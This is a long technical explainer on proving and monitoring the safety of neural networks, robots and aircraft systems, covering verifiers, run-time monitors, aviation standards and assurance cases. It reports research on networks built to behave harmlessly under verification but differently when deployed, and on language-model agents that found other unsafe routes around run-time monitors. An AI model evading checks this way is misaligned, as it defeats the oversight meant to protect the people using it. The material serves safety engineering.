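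A proof of this kind covers every image the generator can produce and no others. If the generator cannot produce an image of a cyclist in sleet, the proof does not cover that case. The generator is part of the model of the world, so its images need to be checked against real ones, just as a simulator's do.

### Statistical guarantees

When a network is too large to verify, two tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a probability instead of a proof. Suppose the robot's camera network estimates the distance to pedestrians, and the developer compares its estimates with the true distances in 999 randomly chosen images. If the tenth largest error is 40 centimetres, the probability that the error in a new image will exceed 40 centimetres is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent.

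The calculation works for a network of any size, and nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. But it requires the new image to come from the same source as the other 999. If the developer collected those in summer, the 1 per cent doesn't apply to snow. The 1 per cent is an average over all images, so the errors could be concentrated among wheelchair users, who are rare in the sample. And a robot that processes ten images a second would make an error larger than 40 centimetres about once every ten seconds on average.

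A proof over a region covers every input in it, so a single counterexample makes the property false, however unlikely the robot is to meet that input. This helps when an attacker might choose the input, but is less useful to an official who wants to know how often the robot will fail to see someone, because the counterexample may be an image that no camera will ever record. For a perception network, the official needs the statistical figure more than the proof, along with evidence that the test images resemble the streets the permit covers.

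### The network that actually runs

Verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the robot's computer rounds the result of each operation. In the common single-precision format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because the format can't store 16,777,217 and drops the 1. In double precision the answer is 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer subtracts before it adds. Processors that do many additions in parallel may do them in a different order from one run to the next.

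In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Such a network can appear harmless during verification but give different answers on the target machine. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Running the verifier with exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the deployed network would still round. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard had already used numerical error to mislead verifiers.

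A network that nobody has tampered with usually differs only slightly from its idealised version. A developer who needs the robot's speed to stay below 0.5 metres per second can therefore prove that it stays below 0.45 and show that rounding adds no more than 0.05. This margin doesn't protect against a deliberate switch, which can make the deployed network differ from the idealised one by any amount. The danger is greatest when an untrusted proposer supplies the network. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits, as an alternative because its rounding errors have a known limit.

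Rounding also affected the competition. In 2026 the organisers decided to give full points for a counterexample that breaks a property only within a small numerical tolerance, but not to count it against another tool's proof. In a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT reported 17 counterexamples each. At least one problem must therefore have received both a proof and a counterexample, and none of these tools lost points for it. A decision to release a car shouldn't depend on such a borderline result.

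### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation authorities have started to admit learned components in minor roles, and they treat proof as one possible kind of evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics maker, studied the use of proof on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings so that ground crews can plan maintenance. The project's April 2023 report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concludes that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It adds that the tools need to handle larger networks, and it doesn't recommend any particular tool.

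The bearing example suits proof because wear only increases, so people can require that the estimated life never rises when the readings indicate more wear. Collins also submitted to the competition three networks that estimate component life, and their properties included requirements of this kind. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, and 17 of the answers were counterexamples.

The FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) evaluates current verification methods and run-time assurance, and calls for AI-specific standards and certification processes. It also finds that assurance and certification need significant advances before AI systems can support safety-critical functions. The research ended in September 2024, so it doesn't cover the latest verifiers.

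The industry is waiting for a standard numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation electronics, and the engineering society SAE International have been developing it together since 2019. According to a presentation by SAE International & EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee missed that date. In early December 2026, its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting documents, including worked examples, are due in June 2027.

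The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards. It will also go no higher than Level C, so it can't be used for functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on guidance for Levels A and B.

It is less clear how the standard will treat formal methods. In March 2025, EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) announced a video on their use in the draft, so the committee has considered them. The August 2025 presentation doesn't mention them, and describes an approach based on measured performance and acceptable error. For conventional software, DO-333 states which tests a proof can replace and what the developer must show in return. Until the new standard is out, developers can't assume it will include similar provisions for networks. Bezzecchi and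 colleagues say EASA is still exploring formal methods as an acceptable way to show compliance.

The FAA worries that the draft focuses on how developers build a network and not enough on the finished product. It has described characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements. One is sensitivity, the change in output when an input changes slightly, which is close to what verifiers already prove. Expected error and level of confidence are statistical. Data completeness requires training data that cover all valid inputs, which no tool can prove for photographs of streets.

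EASA's rules are also unfinished. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and had not answered the public comments as of September 2026. A concept paper from June 2026 extends the agency's work to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

The FAA has agreed with Collins on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. Collins chose a Level D function, whose failure would have only minor effects, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA has also funded research on a much more demanding case. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE Aerospace develop a safety argument for a Level A system that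 helps an aircraft line up with a runway. The system is a research example and has not been approved.

### Verify, restrict or enclose

A developer who wants to use a network has three main choices:

| Choice | What the developer has to show | Best suited to | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the network | The output meets a condition throughout a region | A few inputs with a physical meaning | The region omits a real situation, or the deployed network behaves differently |
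| Restrict its role | A wrong output can't cause serious harm | Advice, or functions that can only add caution | People rely on the advice, or the machine stops too often |
| Enclose it | Another component blocks unsafe outputs | Commands that a simple rule can judge | The other component lacks the information it needs |

The network that sets the robot's speed has few inputs, so the developer could verify it. Adding a verified limiter after the network usually takes less work. Retraining changes the network's weights, so the developer would have to repeat any proof about the network each time, but not the proof about the limiter. Verifying the network as well would still be useful if the limiter intervened so often that the robot became a nuisance.

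The developer can restrict what the pedestrian-detection network's output can do. The output might be allowed to stop the robot but not to cancel a stop triggered by a separate distance sensor. If the network misses a pedestrian, the sensor can still stop the robot. The developer has to prove that the restriction holds, which involves only ordinary software and the isolation between programs. The restriction must also actually limit the network for the authorities to take it into account. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, neither EASA nor the FAA relaxes its demands on a network just because it is part of a larger system.

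A run-time monitor can check the speed network more easily than the pedestrian detector. It can compare a requested speed with a limit, but it needs another source of information, such as radar, to reveal when the detector has missed a pedestrian. Even then, the detector and the radar may both miss a child standing behind a parked van.

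## Checking actions at run time and falling back safely

A delivery robot's planner may change with every update, and nobody has proved that the speeds and routes it picks are safe. A much smaller program can check each choice just before the motors act on it. In the usual design, called Simplex, an unproved controller runs the machine while a proved monitor keeps predicting whether a simple fallback controller could still keep it safe. If the monitor predicts that the fallback would soon be too late, a switch gives the fallback control.

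Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues write in *ASTM F3269* that Seto and colleagues proposed the name in 1998. In 2001 Sha applied the idea to aircraft as a way of using "simplicity to control complexity". The planner can be as complex as its developer likes, while the fallback might do nothing except brake. A monitor on a moving robot has no time to refer a difficult case to a person, so it either lets the command through or switches to the fallback.

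### What has to be proved

Call a state recoverable if the fallback, taking over at once, would keep the robot safe from then on. At 2 metres per second, a robot 5 metres from a wall is in a recoverable state, and a robot 10 centimetres from it is not. The developer has to prove something about each part:

- The monitor accepts a command only if the robot will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the surroundings do within the limits of the model.
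- The switch passes on the planner's commands only while the monitor accepts them. Otherwise it gives the fallback control within a stated time, including when the monitor crashes and sends no answer.
- The fallback keeps the robot safe from every recoverable state for as long as it has control.

If the robot starts in a recoverable state, every command the monitor accepts leaves it in one, and the fallback can take over whenever the monitor rejects a command. The proof's only assumption about the planner is that it can't interfere with the monitor, and a verified kernel can provide that isolation. ModelPlex can derive the monitor's test from a proved model.

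### When the robot has to brake

Take a heavily loaded robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared, half the rate in the earlier examples. The monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after a command. Until then the robot holds its speed. The clear space it needs is:

```
v·(T + D) + v²/(2·b)
```

Here v is the speed, T the time between checks, D the delay and b the braking rate. At 2 metres per second, the robot covers 0.6 metres before it brakes and 2 metres while braking, so it needs 2.6 metres to stop.

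The time between checks matters because an obstacle can be just far enough away at one check and too close at the next. Suppose the monitor finds 2.61 metres of clear space and lets the robot continue. At the next check, 2.41 metres remain and the monitor triggers the fallback. The robot rolls another 0.4 metres before the brakes respond, then brakes for 2 metres and stops 1 centimetre from the obstacle.

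Sensor error increases the required distance. If the distance reading may be 20 centimetres too high and the speed reading 0.05 metres per second too low, the true speed could be 2.05 metres per second when the reading is 2. The robot would then need about 2.72 metres, so the distance reading must be at least 2.92 metres.

| Change to the example | Clear space needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 m |
| Speed of 3 m/s | 5.4 m |
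| Delay of 0.5 seconds | 3.2 m |
| Braking at 0.8 m/s² | 3.1 m |
| Sensor errors as above | 2.9 m |
| Planner may accelerate at 1 m/s² until the brakes respond | 3.3 m |
| Pedestrian walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 6.05 m |

The speed limiter makes it reasonable to assume constant speed for a robot already at its top speed. A slower robot could still accelerate after the check, so the monitor has to allow for that.

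### Shields, barrier functions and reachability

A single formula is enough to decide which commands to allow when a robot only brakes in a straight line, but machines that also steer, climb or avoid several people need a more general method.

A shield is a precomputed table of the commands that are safe in each state. Engineers divide distances and speeds into steps and mark every state in which the robot has hit something. They also mark each state in which every available command could lead to a marked one, and repeat this until no new states are marked. The shield allows only commands that are certain to lead to unmarked states. Looking up a command takes almost no time, but the table can become enormous. With distances up to 10 metres in 10-centimetre steps and 21 possible speeds, the robot has 2,100 states. Adding a pedestrian who may be anywhere in a 10-metre square, measured in the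 same steps, raises this to 21 million, and adding a second pedestrian raises it to 210 billion.

A control barrier function, h, gives each state a number that is zero or more when the state is safe. The monitor allows a command u only if it satisfies this inequality:

```
∇h(x) · ( f(x) + g(x)·u )  ≥  −α·h(x)
```

The state is x, f describes how the state changes without a command, g describes the command's effect, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The left side is the rate at which h changes. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly the inequality allows it to fall, so h never becomes negative.

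For the robot, ignoring delays, h can be the distance d minus the braking distance v²/2. If a is the acceleration that the planner requests, the inequality becomes:

```
−v·(1 + a)  ≥  −α·(d − v²/2)
```

With α at 1 per second and a speed of 2 metres per second, the robot may accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared when it is 5 metres from the wall. At 4 metres it may only hold its speed, at 3 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 2 metres it must brake fully. With α at 5, it can hold its speed until it is 2.4 metres from the wall. A lower α therefore makes the robot brake earlier but more gently.

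If the planner's command fails the test, a small optimisation finds the nearest command that passes. Finding h is harder, because engineers have to prove that in every safe state the machine can carry out at least one command that satisfies the inequality. Full braking always satisfies it here, but a car that must also stay in its lane may have no such command. The inequality also assumes continuous control, so a robot that checks ten times a second needs an extra margin.

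A reachability check calculates everywhere the robot could be during its next movement and the fallback after it, and everywhere people could be at the same moments. It allows the movement if the two never overlap. The robot in the example takes up to 2.3 seconds to stop. In that time, a pedestrian walking at up to 1.5 metres per second could reach any point within 3.45 metres, an area of about 37 square metres. In a crowd, these areas soon cover the whole pavement.

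| Method | Computation | Conservatism | Required model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Heavy in advance, trivial while running | Low if the steps are small | A finite list of states and of every move the surroundings can make |
| Control barrier function | Finding h is hard, each check is quick | Depends on h and α | Equations of motion, including each command's effect |
| Reachability | Repeated at every check, or very heavy in advance | Grows with the time ahead and other people's freedom to move | Equations of motion, with limits on disturbances and other people |

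The 2.6-metre rule is a reachability check that an engineer worked out by hand. A maker of slow robots may not need anything more.

### From the formula to the monitor's code

A monitor can be faulty even if its threshold is right. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, address this problem for Copilot, a language (unrelated to the AI assistants of that name) that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer writes the monitor as formulas about streams, which are endless sequences of values such as temperature readings, and Copilot's compiler turns the formulas into C. A tool called CopilotVerifier then proves that the C program matches the formulas. The team built CopilotVerifier in just under a year. Proving the compiler itself correct, as CompCert's developers did for theirs,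 would have taken much longer, but the tool has to run again for every new monitor.

One of their examples is a thermostat. It averages the last five temperatures and calls one function if the average is below 18 degrees and another if it is above 21. The formulas refer to the whole stream, whereas the C program stores only five values and overwrites the oldest. CopilotVerifier proves that the two stay in step, a relation that computer scientists call bisimulation:

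1. At the start, the five stored values equal the first five values of the stream.
2. If the stored values match the stream before a step, they also match after it, whatever the values are.
3. In every step, the formulas and the C program call the same functions with the same values.

The tool turns these conditions into formulas for an SMT solver. The thermostat needs 5 small proofs for the start and 44 for the step. Thirty of those 44 show that the program never reads or writes outside its array.

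Testing the tool on Copilot's own examples exposed bugs in the compiler, and Scott and colleagues cite eight bug reports. Some generated programs accessed memory incorrectly and others didn't compile. In one case, the C version of the sign function returned 1 for an input of zero, although Copilot defines the result as 0. A monitor using that function might treat a parked robot as moving forwards. The developers have fixed all eight bugs.

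NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors that CopilotVerifier had checked. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team supplemented the proof with random tests and memory measurements to show that the monitors wouldn't crash and that their time and memory use was bounded.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

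- The compiler Clang translates the C program correctly into the form that the tool analyses, and the tool's model of that form is right.
- The software library that defines the meaning of Copilot's formulas is right.
- Functions that the monitor calls, such as one that applies the brakes, don't overwrite the monitor's memory. Whoever writes those functions has to ensure this.
- If the developer turns on compiler optimisation for the final version, the optimisation preserves the program's meaning. The tool checks the program with optimisation off.

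By default, the tool also treats arithmetic operations on decimal numbers as unknown. It proves that the formulas and the C program apply the same operations in the same order, but it doesn't check the results, so it can miss a division by zero that both contain. If an engineer types 2.4 metres instead of 2.6 in the specification, CopilotVerifier will still prove that the C program matches it, and the program will brake too late.

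### The aviation standard

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out the Simplex design for aircraft. ASTM first published it in 2017, with drones in mind. It describes how to provide run-time assurance for functions that a developer can't certify in the usual way, perhaps because the algorithm is too complex or the supplier won't release the source code. The standard calls the unproved controller the complex function and the fallback the recovery function. It adds an input manager, which checks sensor data for consistency before the monitor uses them.

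The monitor, switch and fallback must meet the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the complex function would have needed Level A, these three parts need Level A instead. The developer does the same rigorous work, but on much less code.

The developer also has to show that every condition in which the complex function may operate has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can deal with it. If either is missing, the developer must add it or forbid operation in that condition. Suppose fog reduces the delivery robot's sensor range to 2 metres. At 2 metres per second the robot needs 2.6 metres to stop, so the fallback is no longer adequate, and the robot has to slow to about 1.7 metres per second or stay indoors.

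Under F3269, developers write requirements for the monitor and the other parts, then verify them by "acceptable engineering practices", which need not include machine-checked proof. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) goes further and recommends ideally using formal methods to verify that the architecture permits only safe behaviour, so that unexpected behaviour by the learned component would not affect safety.

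### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The first worked example in F3269 is a ground-collision avoidance system. The US Air Force has used one, Auto GCAS, in F-16 fighters since 2014. A human pilot takes the place of the unproved controller, as the standard allows. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns or lose track of which way is up, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

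The system compares the aircraft's path with a stored terrain map. According to the military aviation website Fighter Sweep, if the system predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. This fallback is much simpler than combat maneuvers.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a web page from the F-16's manufacturer, credits the system with 12 saves and 13 pilots' lives. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. The pages are undated, so the counts may differ only because they were last updated at different times. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the system has also prevented F-22 crashes. In 2019, the Air Force's testers recommended a version for the F-35.

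A dozen saves are strong evidence that a simple last-moment manoeuvre can prevent real crashes. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many times the system should have acted and didn't. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these F-16 deaths is an estimate of what the system covers, not a measured result. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in late 2014, but the Air Force had only begun installing the system that September, so their aircraft may not have had it. Public figures for losses with the system switched on are hard to find.

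The same is true of unwanted activations, although the designers took them seriously. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why they ranked avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. A fighter that pulls up during a low-level attack may put its pilot in danger, and pilots may switch off a system they don't trust. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) found that test pilots' trust depended partly on an algorithm free of nuisance activations and on recoveries that resembled what a pilot would do. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* mentions changes since 2010 to the system's predictions, recoveries and altitude margins, and Air Force Reserve Command reports that testers have worked on fixes for problems found in service.

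To avoid nuisance activations, the system has to wait almost until the point of no return, which can come quickly. In April 2018 an F-16 pilot of the Thunderbirds display team lost consciousness in a dive. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft was descending at 38,500 feet per minute when he stopped controlling it, and it could no longer recover below 2,300 feet. The altitudes in the report imply that an automatic system would have had about two seconds to act. The pilot moved the controls again about a second before impact and died in the crash.

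### Blind sensors, false alarms and bad switches

A monitor can't respond to an obstacle or mountain that its data don't show. In December 2023 an F-16 crashed off South Korea after its combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather. The backup also failed, and the pilot ejected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024). Any monitor that compares position with a map would be useless after such a failure, though the crash is not evidence that Auto GCAS malfunctioned.

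Engineers can treat missing or contradictory data as a failed check, and the edge of the sensors' view as an obstacle. This protects a robot approaching a blind corner, but it doesn't help when a sensor reports with high confidence that a pavement is empty and there is a child on it.

False readings cause the opposite problem. If one check in 10,000 wrongly reports an obstacle, a robot that checks ten times a second stops needlessly about 3.6 times an hour. The developer could require two bad readings in a row before braking. If the errors were independent, false stops would drop to about one every 2,800 hours, but the wait would add 0.1 seconds and raise the required clear space from 2.6 to 2.8 metres. But errors are often not independent, since a reflection in a shop window may last for several readings.

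Switching between the planner and the fallback can also make the robot move erratically. Suppose the robot follows a pedestrian and the measured gap hovers around the threshold. The fallback brakes, the gap grows slightly, the planner accelerates, and the cycle repeats, so the robot lurches. Engineers can prevent this by letting the fallback keep control until the robot has stopped, or until the gap exceeds the threshold by, say, half a metre. The proof then has to cover returning control to the planner as well as taking it away. A fallback that steers may also make the robot swerve as it takes over if it starts from an outdated steering angle.

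When a robot has several monitors, one may trigger braking while another requires the robot to keep moving. Nagarajan and colleagues point to research that ranks such conflicting responses by risk. Somebody has to set that ranking before the robot is deployed, by judging which harm is worse.

### When stopping is dangerous

A robot that brakes halfway across a road may stop in front of a lorry. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, which is why Auto GCAS pulls up. When stopping is unsafe or impossible, the fallback has to bring the machine to a place where it can safely remain, and the machine may only go where it can still reach such a place.

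At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 3.5 seconds to cross a road 7 metres wide. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 49 metres in that time. The monitor therefore has to decide at the kerb, with a clear view of at least that distance plus a margin for delays and the robot's own length. If the robot's sensors reach only 30 metres, it has to use a different crossing. A clear view isn't enough if people block the far kerb once the robot is on the road. To cover this case, the developer must either prove that the robot can turn back in time or rely on drivers to stop.

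Moving to a safer place can also injure someone. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car run by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The car stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It then pulled over to get out of traffic, which is a sensible fallback after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

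Developers also put run-time checks around software agents, which are language models that send messages, change files or make payments. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that run-time monitoring was the most mature way of enforcing safety rules. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent. But the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, and an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, monitors blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main findings their lowest rating for certainty. Stopping a software agent is usually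 physically safe, but it doesn't undo a payment the agent has already made.

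## Combining proofs, tests and assumptions in one case

A manufacturer applying to run delivery robots on a city's pavements may have a proof of the speed limiter, a kernel that another team verified, results from braking tests on wet leaves, and error statistics for the pedestrian detector. None of these shows on its own that the robot is acceptably safe. The assurance case has to connect them, and there can be mistakes in those connections even if each piece of evidence is correct.

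### How a proof enters the case

Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's stricter form of assurance case, brings in a piece of evidence in two steps. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". For the limiter, the two claims might look like this:

```
USEFUL CLAIM: the motors never receive a request above 2 m/s
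    MEASURED CLAIM: the proof checker accepted the certificate for
                    limiter version 3.1 and the stored specification
        EVIDENCE: the certificate and the checker's log
    SIDE-CLAIM: the robot runs version 3.1;
                the compiler preserved its meaning;
                every motor command passes through the limiter;
                no other program can change the limiter's memory
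```

Few people will dispute the measured claim, because anyone can run the checker again. The useful claim goes further, and the side-claim lists the conditions under which it follows. If a reviewer finds that the robot's maintenance mode sends speeds straight to the motors, the useful claim fails even though the proof is still correct. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt, which is why they keep the conditions separate from the other premises.

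Each condition needs its own evidence. Build records can show which version the robot runs, and the kernel's proof can support the condition about memory if engineers configured the kernel correctly. Somebody has to search the code and wiring for other routes to the motors.

Test results support a case in the same way. The measured claim might be that the tests reached a certain level of coverage, and the useful claim might be that the program contains no unreachable code. The side-claim would then include the condition that the testers measured coverage on the compiled program, since the compiler may have added or removed code.

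To test whether evidence discriminates between a claim and its opposite, as Assurance 2.0 requires, Bloomfield and Rushby compare the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. In an example with invented numbers, a correct program passes its tests 98.5 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 33 per cent. Passing raises confidence in the program to 99.5 per cent, which sounds impressive, but the example's assumptions already put it at 98.5 per cent before any test. (The input figures printed in the report give about 14 per cent instead of 33, so it seems to contain a slip. A test that passes one bad program in seven is still weak.)

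### Soundness, defeaters and residual doubts

An Assurance 2.0 case is valid if its parts fit together, with every line of argument ending in evidence or a stated assumption. Software can check this. A valid case is sound if its premises are also true, which people have to judge.

The method doesn't accept inductive steps, in which the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such a step is either a fallacy or lacks a premise. For example, 300 successful braking tests don't guarantee that the robot will always stop in time. The developer can repair the step by weakening the conclusion to a failure rate below 1 in 100, at a stated level of confidence, and adding the premise that the tests represent the pavements and weather in the permit. Reviewers may still doubt that the tests represent the weather, but they can now challenge that premise directly.

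Reviewers challenge the argument by attaching objections, called defeaters, to its claims. Suppose someone attaches the objection "maintenance mode bypasses the limiter" to the side-claim. The team investigates by building a small case for the objection. If the objection holds, the developer has to change the robot or the argument. If it doesn't, the team attaches a second defeater that refutes the first, and keeps both so that later reviewers with the same concern can find the answer.

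Teams often keep poor records of objections and the answers to them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers for *Defeater Cards* and derived 16 things a record should contain, such as who raised the objection, which version it concerns and what risk remains after the answer. In one of their examples, the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. The record would have to state the altitudes to which the objection applies. They have tried the cards on two systems so far, but have not studied whether reviewers make better decisions with them.

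The team may stop when the case is indefeasible, meaning they are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. No program can test for this, because any information that would change the decision is missing from the case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, also warn that it may be impossible to supply the necessary reasons afterwards for a system that uses machine learning, because it has no design to derive them from. They suggest placing a machine-learning component where it needs little or no trust, as the robot's maker does by putting a limiter after the planner.

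Some objections remain as residual doubts. The team has to show that the risk from each one, which combines the likelihood that it was wrongly dismissed with the worst that could then happen, stays below a threshold. The number of doubts also matters. For example, if an analysis tool can't decide whether some lines of code are safe and people review them by hand, ten such reviews might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

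### Checking the ArduCopter case

CLARISSA is a set of Assurance 2.0 tools from the aerospace company Honeywell, the safety consultancy Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas. DARPA funded it under ARCOS, a programme to automate and speed up software certification. In *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues used the tools to build a case that ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot, is fit for surveillance flights inside a fixed boundary. The case has three branches: the requirements describe what people want, the program meets them, and the program has no unacceptable effects.

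Parts of the case are built from reusable templates called theories. One covers static analysis and lists the evidence its users must supply. Experts can assess a template once, and reviewers of later cases then need only check whether it fits.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) explains how the tools check a case's meaning as well as its structure. The person writing the case labels each claim with an object, a property and an environment, such as "ArduCopter software", "fit for purpose" and "intended environment". The tools translate the labelled case into a logic program and check it against rules. One rule prohibits describing the same software as both free of vulnerabilities and subject to residual security risks. Another allows a claim of conformance with DO-178C testing only if the case includes passed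 tests and two kinds of coverage. A third requires every assessment to be complete, and applying it revealed a security assessment that nobody had marked as complete.

The tools' results depend on how authors label the evidence. If an author labels a test report "passed", the tools treat that as a fact, however poor the tests were. They find only the contradictions that somebody wrote a rule for. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases, but they don't count the errors the tools found or missed. Most of the defeaters the team recorded for ArduCopter concerned inadequate justifications and missing evidence. Varadarajan and colleagues say human evaluators still have to attest that every justification holds, the evidence is strong enough and the residual risks are negligible.

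### Generating the evidence

In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate how evidence is produced. An engineer models the robot's software in RoboChart, a graphical language with a precise mathematical meaning, and writes each requirement by filling in a sentence template. The tools turn the sentences into formulas and pass each formula to the model checker FDR, the probabilistic model checker PRISM or the proof assistant Isabelle. They then replace the old result in the assurance case with the new one, even if the check fails. Isabelle handled the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle, whose model contains real numbers that FDR can't process.

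Filling in a template takes 5 to 10 minutes, and the automated translation takes less than a second. An expert could write a formula by hand in 3 to 10 minutes, so the tools may save experts little time at first. The tools save more time whenever the software changes, because they can rerun every check.

One of the four case studies is a robot that carries mail between eight offices, moving at random and using one unit of battery for each move. The top claim is that it delivers the mail. Three requirements support this claim:

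- At each office, the probability that the robot runs out of power there is below 0.5.
- It makes more than eight moves on average before the battery is empty.
- There is at least one sequence of moves in which it never gets stuck.

PRISM confirmed the first requirement for all eight offices, examining about 644,000 states in roughly 40 seconds for each. But the three requirements together are much too weak to establish the top claim. If the probability of running out of power were 0.1 at each office, the robot would still run out somewhere 80 per cent of the time. The third requirement would hold even if the robot got stuck on almost every trip. These weak requirements do no harm here because the example is meant to demonstrate the tools, but the tools would not warn about the same gap in a real case.

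The templates can also guarantee less than their wording suggests. Another robot in the paper looks for dangerous gas, and when its stop signal occurs, the flag signal "shall also be seen". The resulting formula only rules out other events between the two signals, so a program that froze after the stop signal would pass. The engineer needs the separate deadlock check to exclude such a program.

| Part of the case | What a machine can check | What people have to judge |
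|---|---|---|
| Structure | Every claim has support or is a stated assumption | Whether the top claim is the right one |
| Proofs | The certificate proves the stored statement | Whether the statement and the model fit the robot and the street |
| Tests | The right version ran and passed | Whether the tests resemble real use |
| Reasoning | The labels match a template and break no listed rule | Whether the smaller claims are enough |
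| Defeaters | None is still open | Whether the answers are good, and what nobody has asked |

### Objections and cases written by AI

Language models can produce objections to an assurance case faster than people can assess them. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) studied 171 objections that a model had raised against two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One objection was that the collider's case relies entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam loss.

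Two safety experts scored each objection from 0 to 2 on what was wrong, where in the case it was and why it mattered, and they often disagreed. In the cruise-control case, their "why" scores matched on 42 of 75 objections, which is no better than chance given how often each expert used each score. Their best result on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.44.

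Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program on the objections that the experts had scored alike. Its average F1 score, a measure that combines two kinds of classification error, was 0.84 out of 1, so it can imitate the experts fairly well where they agree. This doesn't show that it can identify the objections that matter for safety. The training data also left out the objections on which experts disagree, and a reviewer needs the most help with these.

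Other researchers use language models to write or review whole cases. Rohlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison that rated AI-written cases "relatively good" but not sufficient to certify critical systems without human involvement. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposed using the models as reviewers, which it says earlier work on language models and assurance had not addressed. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) shows that AI-written cases connect their claims in a different pattern from human-written ones. Most of the models in this research belong to the GPT-4 generation, so current ones probably write better cases. But better writing could also make a missing hazard harder to notice, and a model that overlooked a hazard when writing a case may overlook it again when reviewing that case.

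### Ten claims at 99 per cent

Suppose that the robot's case rests on ten claims, that all ten have to be true, and that reviewers are 99 per cent confident in each. Confidence here means a person's estimate of the probability that a claim is true. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is:

```
0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904
```

If reviewers don't know how the claims depend on each other, they can add up the doubts. Ten claims with 1 per cent doubt each give a total doubt of at most 10 per cent, so the confidence that all ten are true is at least 0.90. With a hundred such claims, this lower bound falls to zero, while multiplying the confidences as if the claims were independent gives 0.37.

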